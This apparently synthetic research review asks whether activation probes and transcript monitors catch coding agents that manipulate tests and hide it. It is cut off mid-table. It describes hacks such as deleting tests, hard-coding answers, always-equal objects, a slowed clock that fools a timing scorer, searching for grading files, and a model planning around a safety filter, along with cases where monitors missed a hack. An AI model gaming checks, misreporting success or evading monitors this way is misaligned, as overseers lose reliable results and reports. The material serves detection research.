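# Do deception probes and monitors detect concealed test manipulation in agent transcripts?

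## What test manipulation is, and what each kind of detector reads

A coding agent is a language model that works on software with some independence. It opens and edits files, runs commands, and then reports to a user what it has done. The work usually counts as finished when it passes automated tests, which are short programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the output with an expected value. An agent that can edit the code can often edit the tests too, and can then pass them without doing the job. Agents sometimes do this without being asked, and METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published examples from its own test runs. A transcript is the full record of a run, containing the instructions, the agent's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results, and the final report.

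Suppose a function that counts the days between two dates passes nine of its ten tests. The tenth checks that 28 February to 1 March 2024 is 2 days, but the function ignores leap years and returns 1. A user asks an agent to fix the function and leave the tests alone. The agent can repair the code. It can delete the leap-day test and tell the user, or delete it and report that all tests pass. It can also leave the code broken and claim success.

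| | Faithful report | Misleading report |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests not manipulated** | Repairs the function and says so, or fails and says so | Leaves the function broken and claims success |
| **Tests manipulated** | Deletes the leap-day test and says so | Deletes the leap-day test and reports that all tests pass |

The bottom row contains the cases where the agent hacked, and the right-hand column contains those where it deceived the user. Only one cell involves both, where the agent deletes the test and hides the deletion in its report. An agent that deletes the test but tells the user has hacked without deceiving anyone, while one that announces a fix it never made has misled the user but hasn't hacked.

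### The act

Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the intended task. The term comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by giving its behaviour a numerical reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes the usual setup for software, in which the agent receives a repository snapshot and a bug description and is rewarded based on tests run on whatever it leaves behind. Passing tests only approximates a correct fix, so training reinforces a hack that passes just as it would a real solution.

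Test manipulation is reward hacking aimed at the tests. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) divides it into tampering with whatever decides correctness (tests, expected outputs, markers that skip a test) and writing code that fits only the visible tests. Deleting the leap-day test or changing its expected value from 2 to 1 is tampering. The agent could instead add a line that returns 2 whenever the start date is 28 February 2024. All ten tests would pass with the test file untouched, but the function would still return the wrong answer for 2020. This special-casing also belongs in the bottom row.

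Researchers define test manipulation differently. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EVILGENIE*, a benchmark built to make reward hacking easy, count hard-coded answers and edited tests as hacks but put heuristic solutions in a separate class. One such solution handles small inputs properly and prints 0 for every large one, because 0 is often right. They also don't count deleting test files after the tests have passed, since the agent may only be tidying up. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, is stricter and counts any change to the test files during the run as a hack, even if the submitted solution is correct.

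Failed attempts are also hard to label. Suppose the agent deletes the leap-day test but breaks another test while editing, so the run still fails. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles such cases with two labels. The "act" label applies when the final files contain a shortcut, and the "outcome" label applies when the run also passes the visible tests but fails a hidden set. The botched deletion gets only the "act" label.

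Other experiments label cheating without judging the code. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gives agents tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so no correct solution can pass and every pass is a cheat. This makes the label very clean, but it leaves out agents that tried to cheat and failed.

An honest failure is a run that fails the task without manipulating the score. "Honest" describes only the work, so if the agent tries to fix the leap-year arithmetic, gets it wrong and leaves the tests alone, the run is an honest failure even if the agent then claims success. Jiang and colleagues have a category for honest but wrong solutions. The language model that assigns it is given the problem, the files and the test outcomes, but not what the agent told the user.

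### The report

A misleading report is a statement to the user that contradicts the agent's own record or leaves out a material fact the agent had seen. Concealed test manipulation is test manipulation followed by such a report.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) study a related category, unfaithful reporting, meaning false or unsupported claims by an agent about its own actions and results. They point out that an agent can report unfinished work accurately and describe successful work wrongly. In one of their cases, an agent adds code to create missing database tables and assures the user that the tables will now exist, but the code discards every instruction it is supposed to run. This case involved no changes to tests, and the agent may have believed what it wrote.

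Several experiments record what the agent did separately from what it reported. In Ghosh's pilot study, an agent that declares a task done despite its own evidence of failure gets the label "false_done" if its report hides the problem and "disclosed_done" if the report admits it. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, separately record for each run whether the agent cheated, whether its report flagged the conflict between tests and specification, and whether it claimed that all tests passed. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding agent, has a code for reports that claim passing tests when the transcript contains no passing run, but that code alone cannot produce a verdict of hacking.

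Some runs have no report to judge. In Ghosh's main experiments, a run ends as soon as a submission passes, so the test harness adds a turn prompting the agent for a final report to the user. Without that turn, a deletion would be in the bottom row of the table but in neither column.

### What each detector receives

Detectors differ first of all in their input. The table below follows the concealed deletion through each of them.

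| Detector | Input | What the concealed deletion may leave there |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, the internal numbers the model computes for each token | A numerical pattern that differs from the pattern in innocent runs |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Written reasoning, often together with the actions | A remark that removing the test is quicker than fixing the function |
| Action monitor | Tool calls, their results and file changes, without the reasoning | The edit that removes the test, and a test count that drops from ten to nine |
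| Report-only judge | The final report | The sentence "All tests pass" |

A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads another model's reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes the aim as finding the intent to misbehave. The method needs readable reasoning, which is not always available. For example, the interface through which Ghosh ran Anthropic's models omits it by default. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) compares a monitor that sees the reasoning with one that sees only the prompt, to measure how much the reasoning contributes. The uplift is the difference in accuracy between the best possible monitor of each kind. A prompt-only monitor can do better than guessing if some tasks tempt agents more than others.

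Action monitors range from fixed rules to language models that read the log. A rule that compares the test file before and after the run catches the deleted leap-day test but misses the special case for 28 February 2024, because that leaves the file unchanged. Gomez therefore pairs a file check with a language model that reads the submitted code, and counts a run as a hack if either one flags it. Gabor and colleagues also keep some tests hidden until the agent has finished. A hidden test for February 2020 would expose the special case, but it would also catch an agent that made an honest mistake. All of these methods assume that the log is intact. Ghosh's harness signs each tool call outside the agent's sandbox, where the agent cannot rewrite it.

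A judge that reads only the agent's report is in the weakest position. An agent can write "All tests pass" whether it repaired the function or deleted the test, and the judge can't tell which from that sentence. It can still catch a manipulation that the report discloses or inadvertently reveals. Ghosh runs one judge on three inputs (the full record, the report alone, and the report with a list of changed files), which makes it possible to compare how much each input helps detection.

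### How a linear probe works

A language model splits text into tokens, each about the size of a short word, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has an activation, a list of numbers that later layers use. Qwen3-8B, the model that Jiang and colleagues monitor, has 36 layers, and each list has 4,096 entries. A probe takes these lists as input and leaves the model unchanged.

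A linear probe computes a score from h, the activation at one token. It multiplies each entry of h by the matching weight in w, then adds the products and a constant b, so the score is w·h + b. In an example with three entries instead of 4,096, h = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0), w = (1.0, 0.5, 0.8) and b = −1.0. The products are 0.5, −0.5 and 1.6, and the score is 0.6.

The logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns the score into a probability, so a score of 0.6 becomes a probability of about 0.65. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses this form for its basic deception probe, P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b), where y = 1 means the text is deceptive.

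Logistic regression fits w and b to labelled examples by minimising cross-entropy, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. If the probe gives an innocent example a 60% probability of being a hack, the penalty is −ln 0.4, or about 0.9. At 99%, the penalty is about 4.6, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the weights.

A transcript has thousands of tokens, and their scores must be combined into one. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), which builds probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, starts from the plain average of w·h over all tokens and compares it with methods that take a maximum. The choice matters for long transcripts. Suppose the command that deletes the leap-day test takes up 20 tokens of a 5,000-token run, and that those tokens score 6 while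 all the others score −1. The deletion raises the average from −1 to only −0.97, but it raises the maximum from −1 to 6. With a maximum, though, a single stray token can cause a false alarm, perhaps where an innocent agent reads a comment about removing old tests. One of the probes from Jiang and colleagues averages the eight highest token scores, a compromise between the two methods.

If the final score exceeds a chosen threshold, the probe flags the run. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so the only extra computation is the probe's own small calculation, as Kramár and colleagues note. A monitor built from a second language model has to process the whole transcript again. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, which an outside customer of a commercial model does not normally have.

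Some probes read activations at an added question instead of at the agent's own words. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's answer. They score the transcript once with "Yes" and once with "No", then use the difference between the scores, which cancels what the two versions share.

### Deception probes and reward-hacking probes

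Any two sets of labelled text will yield a probe. What it detects depends heavily on the labels.

A deception probe is trained on examples of lying, usually lies the model was instructed to tell. In a typical design from *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), the user asks whether a statement is true, and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction. The training examples don't involve code, tests or a long series of actions.

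Researchers also disagree about how much "deception" should cover. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome. This excludes errors, hallucinations and known falsehoods without deceptive intent. Hollinsworth and colleagues drop the intent requirement and target statements that the model believes to be false. Most of their training examples contradict something earlier in the same text, such as a tool result, so the label does not depend on guesses about what a model believes.

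In the leap-day example, an agent that has just seen the test fail and then reports that it passes is knowingly making a false statement. If the agent misread the output, the report is just as wrong, but the agent believed it. After the agent deletes the test, "all tests pass" is literally true because the nine remaining tests pass, but it misleads by omission. Hollinsworth and colleagues explicitly exclude such omissions from their target, though it would include the false claim "all ten tests pass."

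The added question can turn a probe for falsehoods into a probe for forbidden actions. When Hollinsworth and colleagues monitor agents, one of their questions is whether the model did anything the user did not ask for, and the lying answer is "No". If an agent deleted the test against instructions, that "No" is false whether or not the agent's actual report was candid.

A reward-hacking probe learns from examples labelled as reward hacking. Jiang and colleagues collect programming runs under prompts that permit shortcuts, and a language model labels each run by inspecting the final code and tests. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tune one copy of a model on reward-hacking examples and another on ordinary instructions, then train the probe to tell which copy produced a text. The probe computes probabilities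 from features extracted from the activations, averages them over tokens and layers, and flags the text if the average reaches 0.5. Because every answer from a given copy gets the same label, any other habit that distinguishes the two copies could also influence the probe's weights.

A reward-hacking probe should flag the deleted test even when the agent admits the deletion, whereas a deception probe should ignore the admitted deletion and flag the false claim of a fix. Good results for one kind of probe are therefore not direct evidence about the other.

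### How to score a detector

Once a detector has a threshold, three rates describe its performance. Recall is the share of hacked transcripts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of innocent transcripts that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are hacked. Lowering the threshold raises recall, but it usually raises the false positive rate too.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the chance that the detector gives a random hacked transcript a higher score than a random innocent one, with ties counting half. If two hacked transcripts score 0.9 and 0.4, and three innocent ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hacked transcript scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Jiang and colleagues pair only transcripts from the same programming problem, then average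 over problems, so that a detector can't score well merely by recognising problems where cheating is more likely.

The mix of transcripts can completely change a detector's AUROC. If a detector that identifies misleading reports perfectly is scored on hacking, with 25 runs in each cell of the two-by-two table, it flags half of the hacked runs and half of the others, for an AUROC of 0.5. If the disclosed deletions and the false claims of a fix are then removed, every hacked run has a misleading report and every other run has an honest one, so the same detector scores 1.0.

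A detector with a high AUROC can also fail at the strict thresholds that a busy reviewer needs. If every hacked run scores higher than 95% of the innocent runs but lower than the other 5%, the AUROC is 0.95. Any threshold that flags fewer than 5% of innocent runs then catches no hacks.

Precision depends on how common hacking is. If 2% of 10,000 transcripts are hacked, a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate will flag 180 hacked transcripts and 490 clean ones, for a precision of about 27%.

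| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hacked** | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| **Innocent** | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| **Total** | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Of the 670 flags, 180 are correct, so precision is about 27%. The same detector would have a precision of about 95% on a test set in which half the transcripts are hacked. With the original 2% of transcripts hacked, cutting the false positive rate to 1% would leave 98 false alarms and raise precision to about 65%, provided recall stayed at 90%.

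## The case that a model's activations give the manipulation away

An agent that deletes the leap-day test presumably computes that the deletion will turn a failing run into a passing one. That computation happens in its activations even if the agent never mentions it in its reasoning or report. If activations differ consistently between hacked and honest runs, a probe can catch even unmentioned hacks with very little compute.

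Researchers have good evidence that such a difference exists, but less evidence that it contains information missing from the code and the written reasoning, or that it amounts to the model knowing it is cheating.

### Telling hacks from honest attempts

In the largest test, Jiang and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, programming-contest problems and up to three turns to solve each one, with test results after every failed turn. In one version of the task, the model could rewrite the test file as well as its solution. In the other, the test file was read-only, so the model could cheat only by hard-coding the expected answers or special-casing the visible inputs. Both prompts encouraged cheating by making the only goal to pass the tests "by any means necessary". Of the 173,561 resulting transcripts, they used 133,009 to train the probes and held out the other 40,552, which came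 from 315 problems not used in training, to test them. About a fifth of the held-out transcripts contain a shortcut.

The main probe reads the activations that the model produces while writing its final turn. For each token it joins the activations from layers 18 and 24 into one list of 8,192 numbers, rescales the list, and computes a linear score:

u = w·LN([h₁₈; h₂₄]) + b

Here LN is the rescaling step and the semicolon joins the two lists. The transcript's score is the average of its eight highest token scores, out of up to 600 in a turn. A probe that averaged over all the tokens reached an AUROC of 0.974, compared with 0.987 for the one that used the top eight.

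The table compares this probe with four other detectors from the same study. Each AUROC compares only transcripts from the same programming problem.

| Detector | What it reads | Extra time per transcript | AUROC, all | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-eight probe | Activations from the final turn | 3.2 ms | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| File features | 22 simple measurements of the final code and tests | 1.2 ms | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
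| Activations plus file features | Both of the above, with two further activation probes | 8.4 ms | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Probe at an added question | Activations after the model rereads the files and a question about truthfulness | 30.8 ms | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 |
| Prompted monitor | The problem, the original tests and the final files | 35.7 ms | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |

The top-eight probe scores a whole turn in a small fraction of the roughly 25 milliseconds that Qwen3-8B takes to generate a single token.

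The added-question probe reads activations after "Did you respond truthfully?" and a filled-in "Yes". Jiang and colleagues trained it on the same hacking labels as the other probes, so its score of 0.993 shows that activations at that point differ between hacked and honest files, but not that the model treats the "Yes" as a lie. The question makes the model process about 459 extra tokens per transcript. Giving the probe the whole conversation as well as the files lowered its score slightly, to 0.990.

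The prompted monitor's score of 0.785 is a poor guide to how well language-model monitors can do. The monitor was Qwen3-8B itself, with its reasoning switched off, answering one yes-or-no question about whether the submission took a shortcut. It did almost as well as the probes on read-only tests but badly on edited ones. On the problems with editable tests, a rule that treats a shorter final turn as more suspicious would score 0.784, well above the monitor's 0.672. The comparison doesn't test a stronger model that reasons before answering, which could do much better.

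### What activations add to the files

The file features are a stronger baseline. Fifteen of them describe changes to the tests, such as how many cases the agent removed. The other seven describe the solution, including whether it hardcodes the expected outputs and whether it reads its input. A logistic regression on these 22 features scores 0.985. Jiang and colleagues estimate the top-eight probe's advantage over it at 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.005 to +0.009, so the two are indistinguishable on this measure.

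Activations add more at a strict threshold. With false alarms on 1% of honest transcripts, the file features catch 75% of the shortcuts, the top-eight probe catches 92%, and the combined detector catches 99%. The file features do better where the agent could edit the tests, catching 93% of the shortcuts to the probe's 71%, which makes sense because comparing the old and new test files exposes most of these hacks directly. Among read-only transcripts that passed the visible tests, the probe catches essentially all the shortcuts and the file features catch 88%.

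It is less clear that the probe finds anything hidden. A token's activation reflects the token itself and the text before it, so a probe can score well by using information already visible in the code. In the read-only test set, 93% of the cheating solutions include a comment that names the shortcut. When Jiang and colleagues translated the activations into vocabulary, words like "hardcoded" and "expected" stood out in cheating transcripts, but they caution that much of this reflects the code's wording. Detectors given only the text of the files also do well. A classifier based on word counts scores 0.953, and CodeBERT, a small language model for code, scores 0.969 after fine-tuning.

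The study supports the claim that probes are accurate, take little compute, and improve a detector that already has the files. It offers little evidence about hacks that leave no trace in the code, because the agents had permission to cheat and usually labelled what they were doing. In the leap-day example, a probe would be most useful if the special case were written to look like ordinary date handling.

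### A monitor built before the hacking starts

The HackTrace probes were trained on more than 26,000 labelled shortcuts taken by the model they were monitoring. A developer who fears that the next round of training will teach a model to cheat has no such examples yet. In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) aim to build a monitor in advance. They contrast their approach with studies that fit probes to models that already misbehave. One of these studies is *Monitoring and Discovering Reward Hacking with Internal Representations during LLM Evaluations* (2026), by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

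The experiment started with GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in a coding environment with three known flaws. A solution could return an object that evaluates as equal to anything, so that every comparison with an expected answer succeeds. It could also end the test process early with a success code, or add a file that makes the test runner report failures as passes. The prompt described all three exploits and forbade them. The original model used them in 5 of 1,995 responses. After 360 steps of reinforcement learning in the same environment, an updated version produced 970 responses that the checker flagged.

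Ustaomeroglu and Qu built the monitor without using any of the updated model's responses. They had a different model, Claude Sonnet 5, write 1,035 imitation transcripts. In 534 the writer carries out an exploit, in 247 it considers one and rejects it, and in 254 it solves the problem without mentioning exploits. The researchers then ran the transcripts through the original GPT-OSS-20B and recorded its activations at layer 11, so the original model only had to process text about cheating and never had to cheat itself.

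The monitor is larger than a linear probe. A small neural network reads all the activations up to the current token and compresses them into 128 numbers, z. Training gives it two objectives:

L = L(prediction) + 0.1 × L(labels)

The prediction term rewards values of z that predict the next token's z, which pushes the network to track where the reasoning is heading. The label term applies the logistic function to the first entry of z to get a hacking probability, then compares it with labels that mark where the writer commits to an exploit.

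The researchers then froze the monitor and ran it on 553 responses from the updated model. It separated hacking tokens from innocent ones with an AUROC of 0.995. They flagged a response when at least 20 of its tokens scored above 0.7, which caught every hacked response and produced 14 false alarms. A language-model judge found exploit-related passages in ten of the 14. The reasoning in one of those ten included a plan to use an exploit, but the response ended before the answer, so the checker had no code to label. A linear probe trained on the same texts did worse on both tokens and whole responses.

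This is strong evidence that the signal is stable, because the monitor was applied across both a change from another author's text to the model's own writing and a change from the original model to a retrained one. The prompt also prohibited the hacks, so the result doesn't depend on the model having permission to cheat.

The test favoured the monitor in other ways too. The imitation transcripts showed the same three exploits that the updated model later used, so the monitor was never tested on a hack its builders hadn't anticipated. The researchers who designed the instructions for those transcripts had also read some of the updated model's responses. The token-level score leaves out passages where the model only considers an exploit, which are probably the hardest to classify. The labels for whole responses came from fixed text-matching rules applied to the final answer. A short pattern-matching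 script would therefore have scored perfectly, so the result can't show that activations reveal hacks the text conceals.

### Detection while the agent is still writing

One clear advantage of activations over the files is that they are available before the files are finished. Jiang and colleagues ran their top-eight probe on incomplete final turns without retraining it. The AUROC was 0.79 after the first tenth of the turn, 0.92 halfway through, and 0.98 at nine tenths. The score after the first tenth differed widely between the two versions of the task, at 0.89 where tests were editable and 0.62 where they were read-only.

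These figures don't show that the probe can warn of a hack before it happens. The agent's earlier turns remain in its context, so a high score at the start of turn three may reflect a test file the agent emptied in turn one. Jiang and colleagues measured how much of the turn had passed but didn't measure how long remained before the first line of cheating.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked at that interval directly. They trained a second version of their network without hacking labels, using only the prediction objective, and grouped its values of z into clusters. They then aligned the hacked responses at the first token annotated as hacking. On average, the network's state had begun to move towards the clusters associated with hacking before that token. In one response, the model is trying to write a number as a sum of six others that contain only the digits 0, 4 and 7. The cluster changes as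 the response moves from arithmetic to thoughts about the evaluator, and then to code for an object that compares equal to everything. However, an average shift does not show that the method can reliably flag individual responses, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test this unlabelled version as a detector.

Wilhelm and colleagues studied timing in three other models, from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Their fine-tuning data came from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the stated scoring method on mostly harmless tasks. They made copies of each model in which 0%, 5%, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the fine-tuning examples were hacks, and trained the monitor only on the 0% and 100% copies. The monitor first passes activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features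 from a large dictionary. People can often recognise what a feature stands for.

The average hacking score rose with the share of hacking data in the fine-tuning mix, including for the four mixtures that the monitor had not seen. On those four, the monitor's flags agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers, with F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) from 0.76 to 0.95. F1 alone doesn't show how many of the errors were false alarms.

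During written reasoning, the hacking score followed a different pattern in each model family. In Llama it started high and then fell, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. In Falcon it rose late in the copies with 5% or 10% hacking data and stayed more even in those with more. These patterns held for reasoning budgets from 64 to 512 tokens. If they carry over to coding agents, a monitor that reads only the start of the reasoning would suit Llama but miss much of the signal in Qwen.

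But this monitor learned to tell copies of the model apart, so it could give a high score on the first few tokens just because the copy was trained on a lot of hacking data, even if the copy isn't going to hack in this answer. The HackTrace probes avoid this problem because the same unchanged model wrote both the hacked and the honest transcripts.

### Screening a frontier model's training runs

All of these experiments used fairly small models in environments built for research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an attempt to read a frontier model's activations at scale during reinforcement learning. The company trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then used pairs of contrasting texts to find features for concepts including reward hacking, unsafe behaviour, deception and distress.

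At intervals during training, Anthropic sampled transcripts and recorded each feature's highest value in each one. It flagged a transcript when this value was in the 99th percentile of a reference set. A pipeline built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups where the feature had activated for a harmless reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story about it. Staff then read the most worrying groups.

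Anthropic describes three of the episodes that this process turned up:

- The model searched the file system for files about how its task would be scored, and eventually found the grading criteria. A feature that Anthropic labels "strategic manipulation" was active during the search.
- The model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it opened the computer's application finder and ran shell commands from there. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active.
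- The model had to delete some files, but a bug had left it without the deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active, even though the result was a valid solution to the task.

The first episode is the closest to test manipulation. It shows a practical use for this kind of screening, because searching for the grading criteria leaves the tests unchanged, so a rule that compares test files would not detect it. The third episode shows that the features need careful interpretation, since the model had found a reasonable way around someone else's bug.

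The screening is harder to assess as a detector because Anthropic gives no recall or false positive rate for it, and the three episodes are hand-picked examples. Under the 99th-percentile rule, a single feature will flag about one in a hundred transcripts that resemble the reference set, whatever they contain. If twenty unrelated features each had such a threshold, about 18% of those transcripts would set off at least one. The activations therefore mainly select transcripts for closer review, and much of the detection depends on the later sorting and reading, which both rely on the transcript's text.

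### Does the model know?

A probe can separate hacked runs from honest ones even if the model doesn't represent cheating at all, because the probe may be responding to short answers or to comments in the code. A stronger claim is that the model represents the act as a trick or a violation, and that this representation affects its behavior.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that a model's activations reveal test manipulation. The researchers studied runs by Qwen3.5-27B, of up to 120 turns and about 80,000 tokens each, on coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A language model labelled the sentences in which the agent moved towards a hack and those in which it explicitly declined one. From 24 of the hacking runs, the researchers computed how the average activation in each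 kind of sentence differed from that in the rest of the run. This gave a "hack" direction and a "decline" direction, and they subtracted the second from the first.

The subtraction matters because the two directions overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.35 (0 means unrelated, 1 means identical). Meek and colleagues suggest that both partly encode the end of deliberation, when the agent is about to act. A probe that compared hacking sentences only with the rest of the run could pick up that signal, and would then give false alarms when an honest agent was about to submit.

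They next translated each direction into the words it most promotes. The hacking direction gave "trick", "disguised" and "disguise". The opposite direction gave Chinese words for "confirm", "corroborate" and "correct". These results are suggestive, but programmers can also call a legitimate technique a trick.

The researchers also capped how far the model's activations could move along the hacking direction. One setting of the cap reduced hacking on the contradictory tests from 27% of 60 runs to 3%, while the model solved 77% of the ordinary versions of the same tasks, compared with 75% before. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu nudged activations to lower their monitor's score, detected hacking on 64 problems fell from 37.5% to zero. The model kept all twelve of its honest passes and gained two, although more of its responses ended without an answer. In both cases, changing the signal changed the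 behaviour, so the signal is more than a correlate of hacking.

Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which someone asks the main character a question, and answering honestly would have bad consequences. Pushing the model's activations along the hacking direction made the characters lie more often, and pushing the other way reduced lying by a smaller amount. So a direction extracted entirely from coding runs has some connection with lying. This is the best evidence here that hacking and deception are linked inside a model, but it comes from one model and six story prompts. It also shows only that pushing on the direction can produce lies, not that a probe trained on lies would respond to a hack.

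Anthropic found that when early versions of Claude Mythos Preview overstepped, features suggesting some awareness of danger or rule-breaking were often active. In one case, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and tried to extract them from the memory of the program supervising it. A feature for security risks and data leaks grew stronger as it did so, but Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model knew the act was wrong. In another case, a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting and the model planned a way around the block. Features for evasion and secrecy were active, but a second method, which turns activations into plain-language descriptions, suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. A model can apparently be aware that it is getting around a check but not that doing so is wrong.

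Anthropic also found that when researchers strongly amplified a feature for unsafe and risky code during the search for credentials, the model often stopped and refused to continue. When they suppressed the feature, the model carried on by ordinary means without considering the risky step. A strong "violation" signal may therefore mean that the agent is about to break a rule or that it is about to refuse. A detector that uses such a feature needs honest examples in which the agent considered a hack and turned it down. Meek and colleagues used sentences of this kind to build their direction, and Ustaomeroglu and Qu included such cases in their training texts.

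### What the probes learned to find

The high scores in this section come from reward-hacking probes. Their training labels indicated whether the final files contained shortcuts, whether the model committed to an exploit in a passage, or which copy of the model wrote the text. None of these labels depends on whether anyone was misled.

The experiments could hardly have supplied such labels, because the HackTrace agent returns files without describing its work to a user, and it discloses most of its hard-coded solutions in a comment. The 0.987 result therefore doesn't show how a deception probe would score.

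Anthropic's screening is a partial exception, because its list of concepts included deception and a feature for strategic manipulation produced one of its flags. That feature responded to a search for grading files, before the model had reported anything. This one selected episode shows that such a feature can fire on the act itself, but not how often that happens, or whether a probe trained on instructed lies would do the same when an agent deletes a test and writes "All tests pass".

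## The case that reading the transcript is enough

An agent can delete a leap-day test without mentioning it, but the transcript still records the command or file edit that deleted it. If the agent instead writes a special case for 28 February, the transcript records that code too. A reviewer who wants to catch test manipulation therefore needs only the transcript and enough skill to understand it, and a capable language model may have that skill. A language model that monitors transcripts works on commercial models whose activations outsiders can't read. It doesn't need training on labelled examples of manipulation, and it can support its verdict by citing the command or edit.

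A transcript can plainly show both the removal of a test and the false claim that conceals it. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions for Transluce, which makes software for analysing transcripts. In one session, a user wanted an agent to update a set of tests. The agent couldn't convert one test file, so it deleted the file. It acknowledged the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary it wrote "Integration Tests Converted" with a tick and credited the file with 16 converted tests.

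Zhang found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of sessions, and severe evasion of monitoring in a similar share. These counts include only what somebody recognised in a transcript, so they don't measure how many cases a reader would miss. That requires transcripts in which the agent's behaviour is already known.

### METR's hand-checked transcripts

METR released such a collection, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), in October 2025. It contains 10,919 runs by 21 models on 403 software and research tasks.

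The misbehaviour in MALT comes from two sources. METR searched its existing runs for anomalous scores and for words such as "exploit", "hack" and "fast path", and had a language model flag suspicious runs. People checked every suspected hack, which left 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking. METR also instructed models to misbehave, which produced 1,505 runs of sabotage, deliberate underperformance and similar conduct. Asking models to reward hack didn't work very well, so the hacking results use the unprompted cases.

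People confirmed that 1,014 other runs were innocent. Another 8,229 look innocent, but nobody has checked them individually, and METR estimates that 6% of them are not innocent. METR tested its monitors only on the checked runs.

The monitors were off-the-shelf language models with a simple prompt. Each monitor received the transcript in pieces, each accompanied by the first five messages to provide the task context, and returned a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a reason. GPT-5 did best, with an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking. At a threshold that flagged 5% of innocent runs, the best monitor caught 87% of the hacks. If all 103 cases entered that calculation, the 95% interval from sampling error alone is roughly 79% to 92%.

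Many of these hacks are easy to recognise once found. One agent had to make a fine-tuning script run faster while still training the model. It linked the original, untrained model into the place where the trained one belonged. A reader can see what that command does without looking at the agent's activations.

MALT's hacking category doesn't quite match test manipulation, though. It covers attempts to bypass a task's constraints and failures to follow its instructions, such as writing training examples by hand when the task forbids it. Hard-coded solutions have a separate label, and the main test leaves them out of both the hacked and the benign groups. The special case for 28 February would probably get that label and be left out. Excluding runs with other labels also makes detection easier, because the monitor only has to distinguish hacks from entirely benign work.

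A hack that produced a normal score, used none of the search terms and got past the language model is unlikely to be among the 103 that METR found. The 87% therefore measures how well a monitor finds hacks that people, searches or models had already found.

A monitor can miss a conspicuous hack even when the transcript contains everything needed to catch it. In one run, the agent had to speed up code that runs on a graphics processor. It replaced Python's clock with one that ran at a thousandth of the normal speed, so that the scorer would measure a much shorter time. It explained in a code comment that this would "shrink the notion of time seen by the scorer". The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 and praised its valid optimisations.

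### Different monitors and different transcripts

A single collection can't show whether these results depend on METR's tasks. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) put eleven public datasets into a common format and tested six off-the-shelf models as monitors on six of the datasets. The test set has 5,021 examples, ranging from short answers that exploit a scoring rule to long runs with tools. The monitors were mostly small or inexpensive models, and all received the same prompt.

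Qwen 3.5 Flash had the best AUROC over the whole set, 0.962. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 0.960 with a false positive rate of 2.2%. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored 0.960, but it became unavailable before it could be tested on MALT. The table gives separate results on MALT and TRACE, the two sources with long tool-use transcripts, for the five monitors tested on every source.

| Monitor | False positive rate, all sources | Accuracy, other four sources | Accuracy, MALT and TRACE | AUROC, other four | AUROC, MALT and TRACE |
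|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 3.5% | 96.1% | 80.2% | 0.978 | 0.878 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 2.2% | 95.9% | 82.5% | 0.978 | 0.902 |
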